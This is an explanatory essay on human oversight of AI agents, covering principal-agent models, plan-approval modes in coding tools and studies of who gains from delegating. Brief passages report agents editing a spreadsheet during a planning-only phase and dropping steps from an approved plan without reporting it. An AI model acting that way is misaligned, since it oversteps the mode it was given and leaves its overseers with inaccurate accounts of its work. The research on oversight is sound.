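Rosenthal (2012) concedes in *The Setter Model* that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. A principal with an agent usually has more freedom than a voter, because she can reject a plan and ask for another, or write one herself. Suppose the manager could write a plan for exactly 4 hours, but the effort would bother her as much as being 2 hours off. She would then refuse anything below 2 or above 6. Her power to approve plans is valuable partly because she can write one herself, and a principal who lost that skill through years of approving other people's plans would have to accept worse ones.

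Asking for one proposal after another is less safe when a group votes on them. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) shows that, under fairly general conditions, a proposer who can make a series of proposals to a group of voters gets her favourite outcome whatever the starting point. Roughly, she can win over a different majority each time. A single approver is better protected because every change has to please the same person. A clinic whose partners vote separately on each change an agent proposes might lack that protection.

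### Having the right to decide and not using it

The manager in this example at least knows what she is agreeing to. Often the approver knows much less than the proposer. Aghion and Tirole (1997) analyse this case in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. A superior can have formal authority, which is the right to decide, without real authority, which is effective control over the decision.

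In their model a subordinate looks for a project and recommends the one he likes best. The superior can look into the matter as well, at some cost to herself. If she learns what each project is worth, she picks her own favourite. If she learns nothing, she approves the recommendation. This is a sensible choice, because at least one of the other projects would do serious harm and she can't tell which. Her expected gain, before subtracting the cost of looking, is

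EB + (1 − E)eαB,

where B is the value to her of the best project, E is the chance that she finds out what the projects are worth, e is the chance that the subordinate does, and α is the share of B that she can expect from his favourite.

If the best project would save her 100 hours, E is 10%, e is 90% and α is 0.6, her expected gain is 58.6 hours. In the simplest version of the model, α is the chance that they both favour the same project, and when they don't, his favourite is worth nothing to her. Out of 100 decisions, he recommends something she wouldn't have chosen 36 times. She overrules him in about 4 of these cases and approves the other 32, though she could have refused them all.

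The model also predicts that she will investigate less as her subordinate improves. An increase in E is worth (1 − αe)B to her. If e rises from 50% to 90%, this falls from 70 hours to 46, so she gains about a third less from investigating. Overload and urgency also make her investigate less. Aghion and Tirole mention company directors and outside thesis examiners, who usually have no choice but to approve if they get involved only once the document is finished. Agents can write plans much faster than anybody can read them, so principals will often be in this position.

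This is only a problem if α is well below 1. If the agent nearly always favours what the principal would have favoured, approving without looking saves time and loses little. But the principal can't estimate α without investigating some of the agent's recommendations, so it is probably better to examine a few plans closely than to skim them all. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that repeated requests for approval are a burden, and that handing a decision to a human doesn't help if they lack the context, time or expertise to make it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which sorts agents by the user's role, lists preventing "meaningless approvals" as an open question for the approver role.

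### What would help, and what it costs

**Asking for several rival plans** is the natural way to counter agenda control. Suppose an agent's plans are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 8 on the manager's line, and she can tell which one suits her best. The best of n plans is then on average 4/(n + 1) hours from her ideal. The table assumes that each plan takes 20 minutes to read.

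| Plans | Average distance from her ideal | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 hours a week | 20 minutes |
| 2 | 1.3 | 40 minutes |
| 3 | 1.0 | 60 minutes |
| 4 | 0.8 | 80 minutes |
| 5 | 0.7 | 100 minutes |

Each extra plan helps less than the one before. If she would read for two hours, once, to get a plan an hour closer to her ideal, the fourth plan is worth the 20 minutes it takes to read and the fifth isn't. This calculation assumes the plans are independent, so it probably overstates the value of extra plans, since plans from one model are likely to resemble each other. She could spend an hour reading three versions of a reminder system and learn nothing about transport. She would do better to ask for plans that assume different causes, such as patients forgetting their appointments and patients having no way to get to them.

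Some evidence supports letting people choose among options an AI presents. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) reports that people make better decisions when an AI shortens the list of possible actions and they pick from what remains. With *Morae* (2025), an agent that pauses to show its user the options, ten users made more varied choices than with OpenAI's Operator but took longer.

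A list of the alternatives the agent rejected, with its reasons, takes only a few minutes to read. If the agent writes that it decided against offering transport because few patients lack it, the receptionist can point out that the Friday bus has stopped. The manager still has to check any reason that matters, which takes longer. The list can't include options that never occurred to the agent, and a few weak alternatives may make the chosen plan look better than it is.

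Aghion and Tirole mention that even an uninformed superior can use her authority by refusing approval until the subordinate shows that his project isn't harmful. The manager could refuse any plan that doesn't explain what happens to patients without a working phone. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025) surveys models in which the principal announces in advance which proposals she will accept. She still has to think of the conditions, which is specification work, but a short list takes less time than a full plan.

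**The right to amend** solves the simple form of the agenda problem, since the manager can cross out 8 and write 4. It doesn't help if she has no idea that 4 would be better. Human subordinates who expect their superiors to overrule them also put less effort into finding good projects. Aghion and Tirole conclude that firms do well to overload their managers somewhat, because this makes a promise not to interfere believable. An AI agent doesn't get discouraged, so a principal can amend its plans more freely. She still has to work out the replacement and whether it conflicts with the other steps. Changing when the texts go out is quick, but replacing reminders with transport means making a new plan.

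**Approving the agent's interpretation of the goal before it plans** would have caught the misreading in the clinic's plan. The agent would first write that it aims for fewer appointments marked "missed" and will count a cancellation as a success. The manager could object within a minute, without knowing anything about reminder systems, because she knows best what she wants. This is probably the best of the four remedies for the time it takes.

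It takes longer if she hasn't decided what she wants, and she may have to approve the reading again after seeing some results. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a more thorough version, in which the principal also sets out the values that should guide the agent where its rules run out, and the conditions under which it must stop and hand back control. This takes most of the work of writing a full specification. Agreeing on the goal also doesn't reveal missing steps or options. A manager who has approved "more patients get treated" may still receive a plan of nothing but reminders.

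## What happened when people reviewed agents' plans

Approving an agent's plan saves effort for the principal only if reading the plan is easier than writing one and the result is about as good. Researchers have watched people review agents' plans for everyday errands, spreadsheets and software. Many people changed nothing, and in the one experiment that scored the edited plans, editing made them slightly worse on average. People contributed more by telling the agent things it could not have known.

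### Plan approval in current tools

Coding agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and Cline now have a plan mode. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) describes how these modes usually work. The user switches the mode on and makes a request. The agent reads the existing files and asks questions if the request is ambiguous. It then writes a plan, which the user can approve or send back for changes. The agent starts editing only after the user approves.

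The tools differ in how much input they require from the user. Claude Code and Cursor ask multiple-choice questions and require an answer to each one. Cursor and VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, keep the plan on the screen while the agent works, but most tools don't let the user edit it directly. Excel's Copilot assistant also has a plan mode, which Microsoft based on the prototype that Kumar and colleagues tested. Claude for Excel decides when to ask questions and propose a plan.

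While building their prototype, Kumar and colleagues found that an agent with instructions for both planning and execution sometimes tried to edit the spreadsheet while it was still planning. They therefore built two agents and gave the planning one no editing tools. Withholding tools can stop an agent from acting too early, but it is much harder to make an agent keep to a plan once it has the tools.

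### Editing plans for everyday tasks

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, ran the most detailed experiment on what people do to an agent's plan. They analysed data from 248 paid participants recruited through the website Prolific. Half could add, delete, reword or split steps in the plan before the agent started, and the other half had to accept the plan as it was. Within each half, some participants could approve, correct or replace each action during execution, while the rest let the agent run. This made four groups of 60 to 64 people.

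All participants did the same six tasks in random order. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, and acted in a simulation, so no real money moved. The researchers scored every plan from 1 to 5, with 5 for a plan that covered every requirement and detail. The agent's plans for the currency, credit card and repair tasks were flawed, and its other three plans were correct. The table gives the average plan score and the share of correct final results. Where it shows a range, the two figures come from the groups with and without control over execution.

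| Task | Plan score, unedited | Plan score, after editing | Correct results, no editing | Correct results, editing allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency trades | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 10–13% |
| Check and repay a credit card | 3.0 | 2.9 | 72–78% | 66–75% |
| Book a TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 42–44% | 36–52% |
| Set and change alarms | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 89–95% | 75–82% |
| Book return flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 91–98% | 90–92% |
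| Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6–23% | 3–22% |

Editing clearly helped only with the currency trades. The agent had put both trades into one step, but the system carried out only one action per step, so the second trade never happened unless somebody split the step. None of the 127 people who had to accept the plan got a correct result. Nearly nine in ten of those who could edit it also got a wrong result, even though the tutorial had explained the rule about steps and the screen had a button for splitting them.

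Elsewhere, editing did nothing or made plans worse. About four-fifths of the points lost came from the three plans that were correct to begin with. These already had the top score, so edits couldn't raise it and careless ones would lower it. Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and together they used the delete-step button 394 times, more than twice as often as the add-step button. If anything, the study understates the damage, because He and colleagues excluded four people who had produced more than three poor plans.

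The participants also said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. Among those who couldn't edit, 79% to 97% trusted the flawed plans, depending on the task and group. On the same three tasks, 73% to 93% of those who could edit misjudged their final plan, either trusting a flawed one or doubting a good one. He et al. think the plans' clear, logical layout made them look right. One participant found the planning hard and mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine".

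Reviewing plans also took effort. People who could edit the plans reported more mental strain, time pressure and frustration, and were less confident in the plans. He and colleagues paid the group that controlled both planning and execution for ten minutes more than the expected half hour.

Watching the execution helped with the trip to Japan, where the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request, a mistake nobody could have seen in the plan because the plan was correct. Of the people who could step in during execution, 22% to 23% got the right trip, compared with 6% of those with no control. Across all tasks, the agent got about a third of the results wrong even with a top-scoring plan, mostly because it filled in a wrong detail or failed to produce a valid command.

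Current agents would do most of these errands far more reliably than GPT-3.5-turbo. That does not make the result reassuring, because the better the agent's plans are, the fewer mistakes there are to fix and the more good plans there are to spoil. Let f be the share of plans that are flawed, g the gain in success from editing a flawed plan and h the loss from editing a good one. Editing raises success overall only if

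fg > (1 − f)h.

In this experiment g was about 2.7 percentage points and h about 6.3, so editing would have helped on balance only if at least 70% of the plans had been flawed. Most of the differences behind these averages were not statistically significant, so the 70% is very rough. But people who edit the way these participants did would probably do more harm than good to a current agent's plans for simple errands.

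This result should not discourage principals too much, because the participants had no information that the agent lacked. Each request stated every requirement, and the researchers had already settled what counted as correct, so a reviewer could only catch the agent misreading the request. A real principal usually knows things the request leaves out, like the clinic manager who saw that a reminder would reveal the reason for a patient's visit. The participants also had little reason to care, since a good plan earned them only an extra five pence.

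### A plan mode for spreadsheets

Kumar and colleagues gave people tasks in which they did have something to add. In February 2026, the researchers had 24 regular Excel users each do two tasks with an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some built a household budget and a personal schedule. The others searched one dataset for their next holiday and another for a film to watch. Each person did one task in plan mode and the other in an "act mode", in which the agent started editing at once. The researchers varied the order and limited each task to 20 minutes.

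Plans in the plan mode were short, with at most seven one-sentence steps and no technical detail. Users could edit or reorder the steps, or have the agent carry out only the first few.

People hardly used these features. Only 10 of the 24 changed the agent's first plan in any way, including by chat, and only two edited it directly on the screen. Six had the agent carry out part of the plan and then stop. But they answered 88 of the 99 questions the agent asked before planning. Kumar and colleagues went through the conversations and noted when each new requirement first came up:

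| When a new requirement came up | Plan mode | Act mode |
|---|---|---|
| The user mentioned it unprompted | 46% | 64% |
| In answer to the agent's question | 37% | 1% |
| After reading the plan | 7% | – |
| After seeing the agent's edits | 10% | 35% |

The questions drew out about five times as many new requirements as the plan did. This suggests that much of the benefit of a plan mode comes from the questions and would remain even if the user only skimmed the plan. It also fits the earlier finding that agents that ask questions before coding recover much of what an incomplete request leaves out.

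People stated about as many new requirements in act mode as in plan mode (6.4 and 6.5 on average), but they stated them later. In plan mode they spent 1.4 turns correcting the finished spreadsheet, compared with 2.2 in act mode. The agent also generated about a third less text and code in plan mode, probably because it had less to redo. However, plan mode did not save people time. The average task took 10.4 minutes, compared with 8.8 in act mode.

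The plan-mode and act-mode spreadsheets seemed about equally good. Kumar and colleagues counted the contents of each, without judging how well it would work, and found them similar. For the budget, act mode produced more than twice as many tables but only slightly more features. Of the 24 people, 22 were very satisfied with their plan-mode spreadsheet and 23 with their act-mode one.

People nevertheless preferred plan mode on nearly every question about creativity and collaboration, and 14 of them praised the ability to change the steps, though hardly anyone had used it. They seem to have valued knowing that they could intervene. They may also have preferred plan mode because the researchers, who work for Microsoft, the maker of Excel, had demonstrated its features. Act mode was an ordinary chat window that needed no demonstration.

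The preference depended on the person and the task. It was strong among people building a budget or schedule and much weaker among those searching for a film or a holiday. People looking for a film could judge a suggestion at a glance and ask for another. Nine people tended to state many requirements at the start whichever mode they used, and they enjoyed act mode more. One participant said anybody who had to plan that much might as well do the planning without the AI.

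### How developers build and review plans

Professional developers put much more into their plans. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 developers use their usual coding agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each, then asked them to draw a diagram of how they supervise the work. In the resulting framework, planning is a loop in which the developer and the agent, sometimes with a second AI as critic, revise the plan until the developer is satisfied. The developer then hands over the plan as the instruction, without writing a separate prompt.

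Park and colleagues also read 102 long discussions among developers on Reddit, from May to August 2026. Some of these developers wrote the plan themselves and asked an agent to look for holes in it. Others had the agent interview them until it had no more questions, or had two companies' models write rival plans and correct each other's. Developers also wrote down what the agent must leave alone, such as certain files, and a test for when to stop. One gave the example "done = this test passes and nothing outside file X changes".

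Several developers said that this effort helped later. One reported leaving agents to run for days, and another said that with a tight enough plan the whole job could run in one pass. Such reports are likely to come from people for whom planning worked, and Park and colleagues chose the discussions with the most material on supervision. They did not measure whether more planning led to less correction, and left that question for later research. Planning didn't replace checking. In the first 30 discussions they found 204 passages about planning and 366 about reviewing finished work. One of the 19 developers said that a plan can't hold everything he wants, and that he only sees where the agent has guessed once he looks at the result.

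The 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* in mid-2025 described planning in much the same way. When a problem had several solutions, they told the agent which one to use. One said that if the agent still misunderstood, he wrote the central piece of code himself and put it in the plan. These developers added knowledge to the plan, which the participants in Plan-Then-Execute could not do.

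They were less careful when the work went beyond what they knew. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that they "looked legit". Others said that they usually had to trust the model when they used unfamiliar tools. An expert reviewing a plan outside their field can probably judge it little better than the Prolific participants could.

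Five of the 17 also assumed that if the plan looked good, the agent had followed it and the code was good too, which spared them much of the reading. Plan approval would be very valuable if that assumption were safe, because a plan is much shorter than the code.

### What is in a plan file

Coding agents often save their plans as text files. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026) searched 36,710 public software projects for such files in May and found 85, in only ten projects. One project held 66 of them, and a single developer had contributed 67, so the collection mostly shows how one person works. Most developers probably keep their plans on their own machines, and Cursor had introduced its plan mode only the previous October.

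The files averaged 876 words, or about four minutes of reading at 240 words a minute. The longest, at 5,227 words, would take over 20 minutes. Checking each step against the code would take much longer.

The plans mostly covered what the agent should do, where to do it and how to check it. Of the 85 files, 54 had sections on implementation steps, 46 listed the files to change and 40 covered testing. Only 21 had a section on constraints and design decisions. None was mainly about working out what the software should do or comparing possible designs. Somebody had apparently made the larger choices before these files were written. A reviewer who approves such a plan is checking how a chosen change is split into steps. The developers surveyed by Ververs and colleagues were already willing to hand that part of decomposition to agents.

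Only seven of the 85 files were revised after the developer first saved them to the project. This is weak evidence of how carefully people reviewed them, since most of the editing would have happened before then. Abubakar and colleagues suggest comparing how quickly changes with and without a plan are accepted, and how often someone later undoes them, but they have not yet done this.

### Whether agents follow the plan

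In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) examined 21,120 attempts by a coding agent to fix real software bugs, using four models including GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-R1. The usual plan was to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the code and validate the fix. In other versions, Liu and colleagues removed the plan, dropped or added a phase, changed the order of the phases, or repeated the plan every five steps.

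They scored how closely each attempt followed its plan by taking the geometric mean of three fractions: the share of planned phases that the agent carried out, the share that it carried out in the right order, and a fraction that falls when the agent does kinds of work the plan didn't mention. Suppose an agent finds the code, fixes it and stops, with no tests before or after. It has carried out two of the four planned phases, both in the right order, so the first two fractions are 0.5. It did no unplanned kinds of work, so the third is 1, and the score is (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.63.

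Some models followed the plan more closely than others. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug, and DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan least. On a harder set of bugs, compliance fell by 13% on average. Attempts that followed the plan more closely tended to succeed more often, and agents with the usual plan fixed more bugs than agents with none.

These results are a warning to developers who judge an agent's work by its plan, because the agent can drop a step from an approved plan without reporting it. The results may apply less to approved plans, because Liu and colleagues tested a general bug-fixing routine in the agent's standing instructions, and a plan that names particular files and changes may be easier to follow. The four models they tested were also fairly small or old by late 2026.

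Liu and colleagues also found that agents did worse with a bad plan than with no plan, and that adding sensible phases could lower success when they didn't suit the way a model already worked. A principal who adds a step because it is good practice among programmers, such as running the project's existing tests before starting, may therefore make the plan worse for the agent. Adding and deleting steps may have hurt good plans in Plan-Then-Execute for a similar reason, though He and colleagues didn't test this.

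Repeating the plan every five steps reduced violations and raised success. Some of the developers on Reddit had come up with a similar method, using tools that repeat the goal in every prompt. Repeating the plan takes the principal almost no time, so it is probably a better use of effort than polishing the plan's wording.

### Small steps or one large request

A principal can also review the work in pieces, approving one small step and checking the result before approving the next. This idea is older than language models. In 2012 Kulkarni, Can and Hartmann presented Turkomatic, a system that paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to break a complex job into smaller tasks and carry them out. The person who posted the job could watch the plan take shape and change it. Workers who planned on their own only partly succeeded, and the results were substantially better when that person stepped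 in during the planning and the work.

Kazemitabaar, Williams and colleagues (2024) tried something similar with a language model in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*. One version of their tool showed its assumptions and code one step at a time, and another showed the assumptions, plan and code for the whole job in three phases. People could edit everything. They felt more in control than with an ordinary chat and found it easier to correct the model, but as Kumar and colleagues point out, they did not perform the tasks any better.

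The closest comparison among working developers is Kumar's earlier study, *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), in which 19 developers used an agent on 33 open issues in projects they had contributed to. They resolved about half of the issues, and those who worked through an issue in increments succeeded more often than those who handed over the whole issue at once. The developers chose their own methods, so the difference may partly reflect who chose which method, or which issues were easy to divide. The interviews in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* give a plausible reason why small steps might help. An agent with a narrow task makes fewer decisions without knowing the rest of the program, and the developer can test each piece separately.

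But small steps take more of the developer's time. Some interviewees said they had to reread all the code after every correction, because the agent might have changed something elsewhere. Splitting also saves less time as agents improve, as in the earlier example of the forty-hour goal.

### When reading the plan was worth the time

Plan mode added 1.6 minutes per task for the spreadsheet users and saved them 0.8 rounds of correction. The total time would have been the same with or without it if each round of correction had taken two minutes longer. Corrections to a large piece of software often take far longer than that, since somebody has to find the problem, explain it and check the new version. This is probably why many developers value planning. People doing small jobs that are quick to inspect, such as choosing a film, can reasonably let the agent start at once.

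In the eight-hour task described earlier, a failed attempt takes 90 minutes of the principal's time, an hour to check the result and half an hour to revise the instructions. If reading the plan takes 20 minutes, it saves time when it prevents a failed attempt more than 22% of the time, which is a rough threshold for larger work. A principal who knows the work well, or knows something the request left out, may well prevent that many failures. One who knows only what the request says is more likely to approve a flawed plan or spoil a good one, and would probably do better to answer the agent's questions and spend the 20 minutes checking the result.

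## Who gains from delegating to agents

Someone who knows the work gets more out of an agent's plan than someone who knows only the request, so agents may help some people far more than others. Agents might help the least skilled most, because they can do work that these people can't do themselves. For example, a receptionist who could never have programmed a reminder system can now have one the same day. Or agents might mostly help people who already know how to frame a problem and split it into tasks, because those people were held back by not having enough workers to carry out the tasks.

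### Chatbots helped beginners most

In early trials, AI assistants helped less skilled workers most. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* describes a study of 5,000 customer service staff in which an AI assistant raised the productivity of novice and low-skilled workers by 34% and barely affected the most experienced. A field experiment with consultants at Boston Consulting Group found a similar pattern. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked programmers to write a small web server for *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*. Those with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, finished 55.8% faster, and the results suggested that the tool might help people move into software careers. MIT Sloan reports that when Microsoft, Accenture and a large electronics manufacturer introduced a coding assistant, less experienced developers were more likely to use it and gained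 more from it.

*Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?* reports a randomised experiment in which 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 solved a workplace-style business problem with or without an AI assistant. The more educated group outperformed the less educated one by 0.548 standard deviations without AI and by 0.139 with it, a gap about a quarter as large.

In these experiments, a customer or the researchers set the task, and the AI helped the participant carry it out. Copilot likewise helps only after a programmer has decided what to write. An agent does most of the execution, so the person mainly has to define the task and judge the result, and beginners are likely to be weaker at both.

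### Anthropic's study of Claude Code

*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, June 2026) is the largest study so far of who succeeds with an agent. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. To protect users' privacy, a Claude model read and classified the transcripts, and the researchers saw only aggregate results.

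The model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. Execution decisions included which files to change and which commands to run. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Claude took more actions per prompt when it did more of the planning. It took about 16 when it made over 80% of the planning decisions, and about 8 when the user made over 80% of the execution decisions.

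These shares fit the claim that the human still decides what to do, but they are based on counting every decision equally. Choosing reminders over transport would count the same as choosing when the texts go out. The shares also measure which decisions people kept, and these may include some that Claude could have made.

The model also rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The rating depends little on job title. A senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if she tells Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and notices the case the script gets wrong at month end.

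A session counted as a verified success if the user achieved their goal and the transcript contained hard evidence of it, such as passing tests, committed code or the user's explicit confirmation. The table compares sessions that match in kind, estimated value, month, subject and whether the user worked in software.

| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
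| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Failed after trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels, so a working grasp of the subject seems to help nearly as much as mastery.

Occupation mattered much less. People in software jobs reached verified success in about 30% of sessions, and everyone else in about 26%. In sessions that produced code, the figures were 34% and 29%, and each of the ten largest occupations was within seven points of the software group. This suggests that understanding the problem matters more than knowing how to program. But the lawyers and accountants who use a coding agent are probably not typical of their professions. The model could also infer an occupation in only about 70% of sessions.

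### A rating that partly measures specification

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and outsiders can't check the study's data. The study also covers only interactive sessions, so it excludes automated pipelines and jobs that a user starts with a single prompt and leaves to run, which Anthropic says make up a substantial share of use. Those jobs depend most on a good specification, because nobody is there to correct a poor one.

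The model rated expertise by how precisely users framed their directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected them. The first two are close to the skills needed to write a good specification. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that people who specify well succeed more often, but weaker evidence that they succeed because they know the subject. An expert who types a careless request could get a low rating, and a beginner who copies a colleague's careful prompt could get a high one.

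The outcome may also have influenced the expertise rating. The model rated users from the session's transcript, and when a session goes badly, Claude has more reason to correct the user, which makes the user look less expert. Record-keeping may also explain some of the gap in verified success, since a novice who doesn't use version control or write tests leaves less hard evidence of success. Novices did much better by the looser measure, with at least partial success in 77% of sessions.

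Claude also wrote about 3,200 words per prompt in typical expert sessions and 600 in novice ones, roughly a fivefold gap. After Anthropic controlled for the type and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the Claude model, output rose by only 13% per level of expertise. Expert is four levels above novice, so the controlled gap is 1.13⁴, or about 1.6 times. Most of the fivefold gap therefore comes from the factors Anthropic controlled for. Longer output is also not necessarily a benefit.

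### Succeeding more often and gaining more

The study doesn't compare people working with and without an agent, so it can't show who gains most from delegating. Under the earlier break-even rule, delegating saves time when specifying and checking take less than pH, where p is the agent's chance of success and H is the hours the task would take by hand. Suppose, very roughly, that p is 30% for an expert who needs eight hours by hand and 15% for a novice who needs 24. Delegating then saves the expert time if specifying and checking take less than 2.4 hours. The novice's limit is 3.6 hours, even though the agent succeeds half as often. Someone who couldn't do the task at all might gain more still.

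A lower success rate can therefore still come with a larger gain. But novices may not recognise a bad result. A novice who accepts a faulty script hasn't saved 24 hours, and may not discover the fault until the script fails.

### Whether experienced developers gain more

Suproteem Sarkar, an assistant professor at the University of Chicago, studied developers at 1,000 organisations that used Cursor, which released an agent in November 2024. *The productivity impact of coding agents* (Schulz, 2025), Cursor's own account of the study, reports that junior developers were more likely to accept code from Cursor's autocomplete, while senior developers were more likely to accept code from the agent. According to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, developers with 6.6 more years of experience had a 6% higher acceptance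 rate for the agent's code, a relative difference such as 53% instead of 50%. They were also 1.6 percentage points more likely to send a planning message before asking for code, and developers who planned first accepted more of the agent's code.

Because both tools were part of one product, this is useful evidence that something helps people use agents that doesn't help them use autocomplete. But the difference is small, and acceptance is an ambiguous measure. According to LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025), Sarkar suggests that work may be shifting towards "the semantic activity of instructing and evaluating agents". Schulz suggests that experienced developers may manage the agent's context better, feel surer of their ability to judge its code, or give it tasks with clearer limits. Designers accepted the agent's code 14% more often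 than engineers did, which is hard to explain by better specifications. They may have judged the result by how it looked.

Daniotti et al. (2026) found a sharper divide between senior and early-career developers. They trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions and applied it to more than 30 million contributions by 160,097 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. By the end of 2024, AI wrote about 29% of the functions that American developers contributed. Comparing each developer with themselves over time, Daniotti et al. estimate that this level of use was associated with a 3.6% rise in contributions. Senior developers, whose contributions rose 6.2%, accounted for the whole increase. Early-career developers showed no significant gain, although the newest users relied on AI for 37% of their code and the most experienced for 27%.

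Senior programmers gained more, the reverse of what the team had expected. In a preprint of the same study, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) wrote that heavier use by less experienced programmers would, other things equal, narrow the gap between junior and senior workers. The published version suggests that seniors may be quicker to interpret AI-written code and spot its mistakes. It measures the number of contributions, not their quality. Its data stop at the end of 2024, when most developers were using autocomplete and chatbots, so agents can't explain why seniors gained more. The workplace trials of coding assistants, with tools of the same generation, found that less experienced programmers gained more.

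The two kinds of study may have involved different users. The economist aleximas argues in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that experiments measure what happens when people of every skill level get AI, while aggregate data also reflect who chooses to adopt it, and that skilled and experienced people may be more likely to do so. This only partly fits the Daniotti result, since novices there used AI more, though perhaps on work where it helped them little.

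In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study that includes newer tools, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Adopting agents that work alongside the developer raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 110%. The gain was largest for the least active developers and fell steadily with activity, but was still about 62% for the most active.

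Many of the less active developers are probably managers or experienced engineers who seldom publish code, so low activity doesn't necessarily mean low skill. Percentage gains also look larger for people who start from a low base. With autocomplete, the gain was 85% for the least active quarter and 21% for the most active. An 85% gain on two commits a week is 1.7 extra commits, while a 21% gain on twenty is 4.2. Adopting these agents raised lines of code by 741% but published releases by only 20%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work that remains, such as reviewing changes and launching products. If they are right, the people who can do that work should benefit most as code becomes easier to produce.

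*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) reports a small industrial trial in which robotics developers worked on set tasks with and without an agent over two days. With the agent, they did not complete more tasks, finish faster or write software that worked better. The researchers consider the developers' inexperience with agents a major cause. Generating a matrix of robot trajectories was the only task on which work with the agent matched or beat unaided work on both days.

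Feng, Yun and Wang (2026) found that junior and senior developers both kept control on familiar tasks with clear expectations, by choosing which of the agent's suggestions to accept. The two groups differed on unfamiliar tasks with vague, changing expectations. Those tasks also require the most specification work from the principal.

### What economic theory predicts

Economic theory suggests why chatbots and agents might benefit different people. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) models an economy in which people have equal time but different levels of knowledge. They solve the problems they can and take the rest to someone who knows more. Helping takes time, so less knowledgeable people do routine work and experts handle the exceptions.

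In the simplest version of such a model, if a worker can solve a share z of problems and each request for help takes h units of an expert's time, one expert can support 1/(h(1 − z)) workers. Suppose h is 0.1 and AI agents can solve the routine half of all problems alone. One expert can then support 20 agents. If computing power is plentiful, each agent costs what it could produce alone, which is 0.5. An expert who can solve 90% of problems then earns 20 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 8, and one who can solve 70% earns 4. Working alone, they would produce 0.9 and 0.7, so agents widen the income gap between them from 0.2 to 4.

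Someone who can solve only 30% of problems needs help with the other 70%, which takes 0.07 units of an expert's time. At the top expert's new price of 8, that help costs 0.56 and leaves them 0.34, hardly more than the 0.3 they could produce alone. They therefore turn to a less knowledgeable helper, who charges less.

The predictions change with what the AI knows and whether it can work alone:

| Kind of AI | Least knowledgeable people | Most knowledgeable people |
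|---|---|---|
| Works alone, knows as much as a routine worker | Lose | Gain |
| Works alone, knows as much as an expert | Gain | Gain |
| Only advises | Gain most | Gain less than from AI that works alone |

An AI that only advises, such as a chatbot, gives less knowledgeable people cheap help without competing with them for work. This matches the customer service trial. Ide and Talamàs also find that total output is higher when AI can work alone, so a government that restricted agents to giving advice would reduce both inequality and output.

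The model leaves out the time experts spend specifying tasks. Problems arrive ready to attempt, and experts step in only when a worker is stuck. Suppose the expert must also spend 0.05 units of time specifying each agent's work. Each agent then takes 0.1 units of the expert's time instead of 0.05, so the expert can support only 10 agents and earns 4 instead of 8. A second expert with the same knowledge who specifies five times as fast could support nearly 17 agents and earn about 6.7. Skill at specifying would then be worth paying for separately from knowledge of the subject.

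The least knowledgeable people gain from more advanced autonomous AI because it can answer their hard questions. Today's coding agents are arguably close to that level for many programming problems. They are worse than an organisation's own staff at answering questions specific to that organisation. For example, a clinic's receptionist can better judge whether the clinic is more concerned about idle doctors or untreated patients.

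### Managing people and managing agents

If specifying and checking are the main human contributions, managers should be good at delegating to agents. Anthropic found some support for this. Among the ten largest occupations in its study, managers had the highest verified success rate in sessions that produced code, slightly above software engineers.

There are two reasons to doubt managers' apparent advantage. Managers may be more likely to tell Claude that they got what they asked for, which counts as evidence of success. The model also inferred people's occupations from the transcripts, so it may have classed some users as managers because they delegated and specified tasks like managers. Anthropic suggests that in that case, perhaps "acting like a manager confers greater success", but the result would then be weak evidence about people who manage staff.

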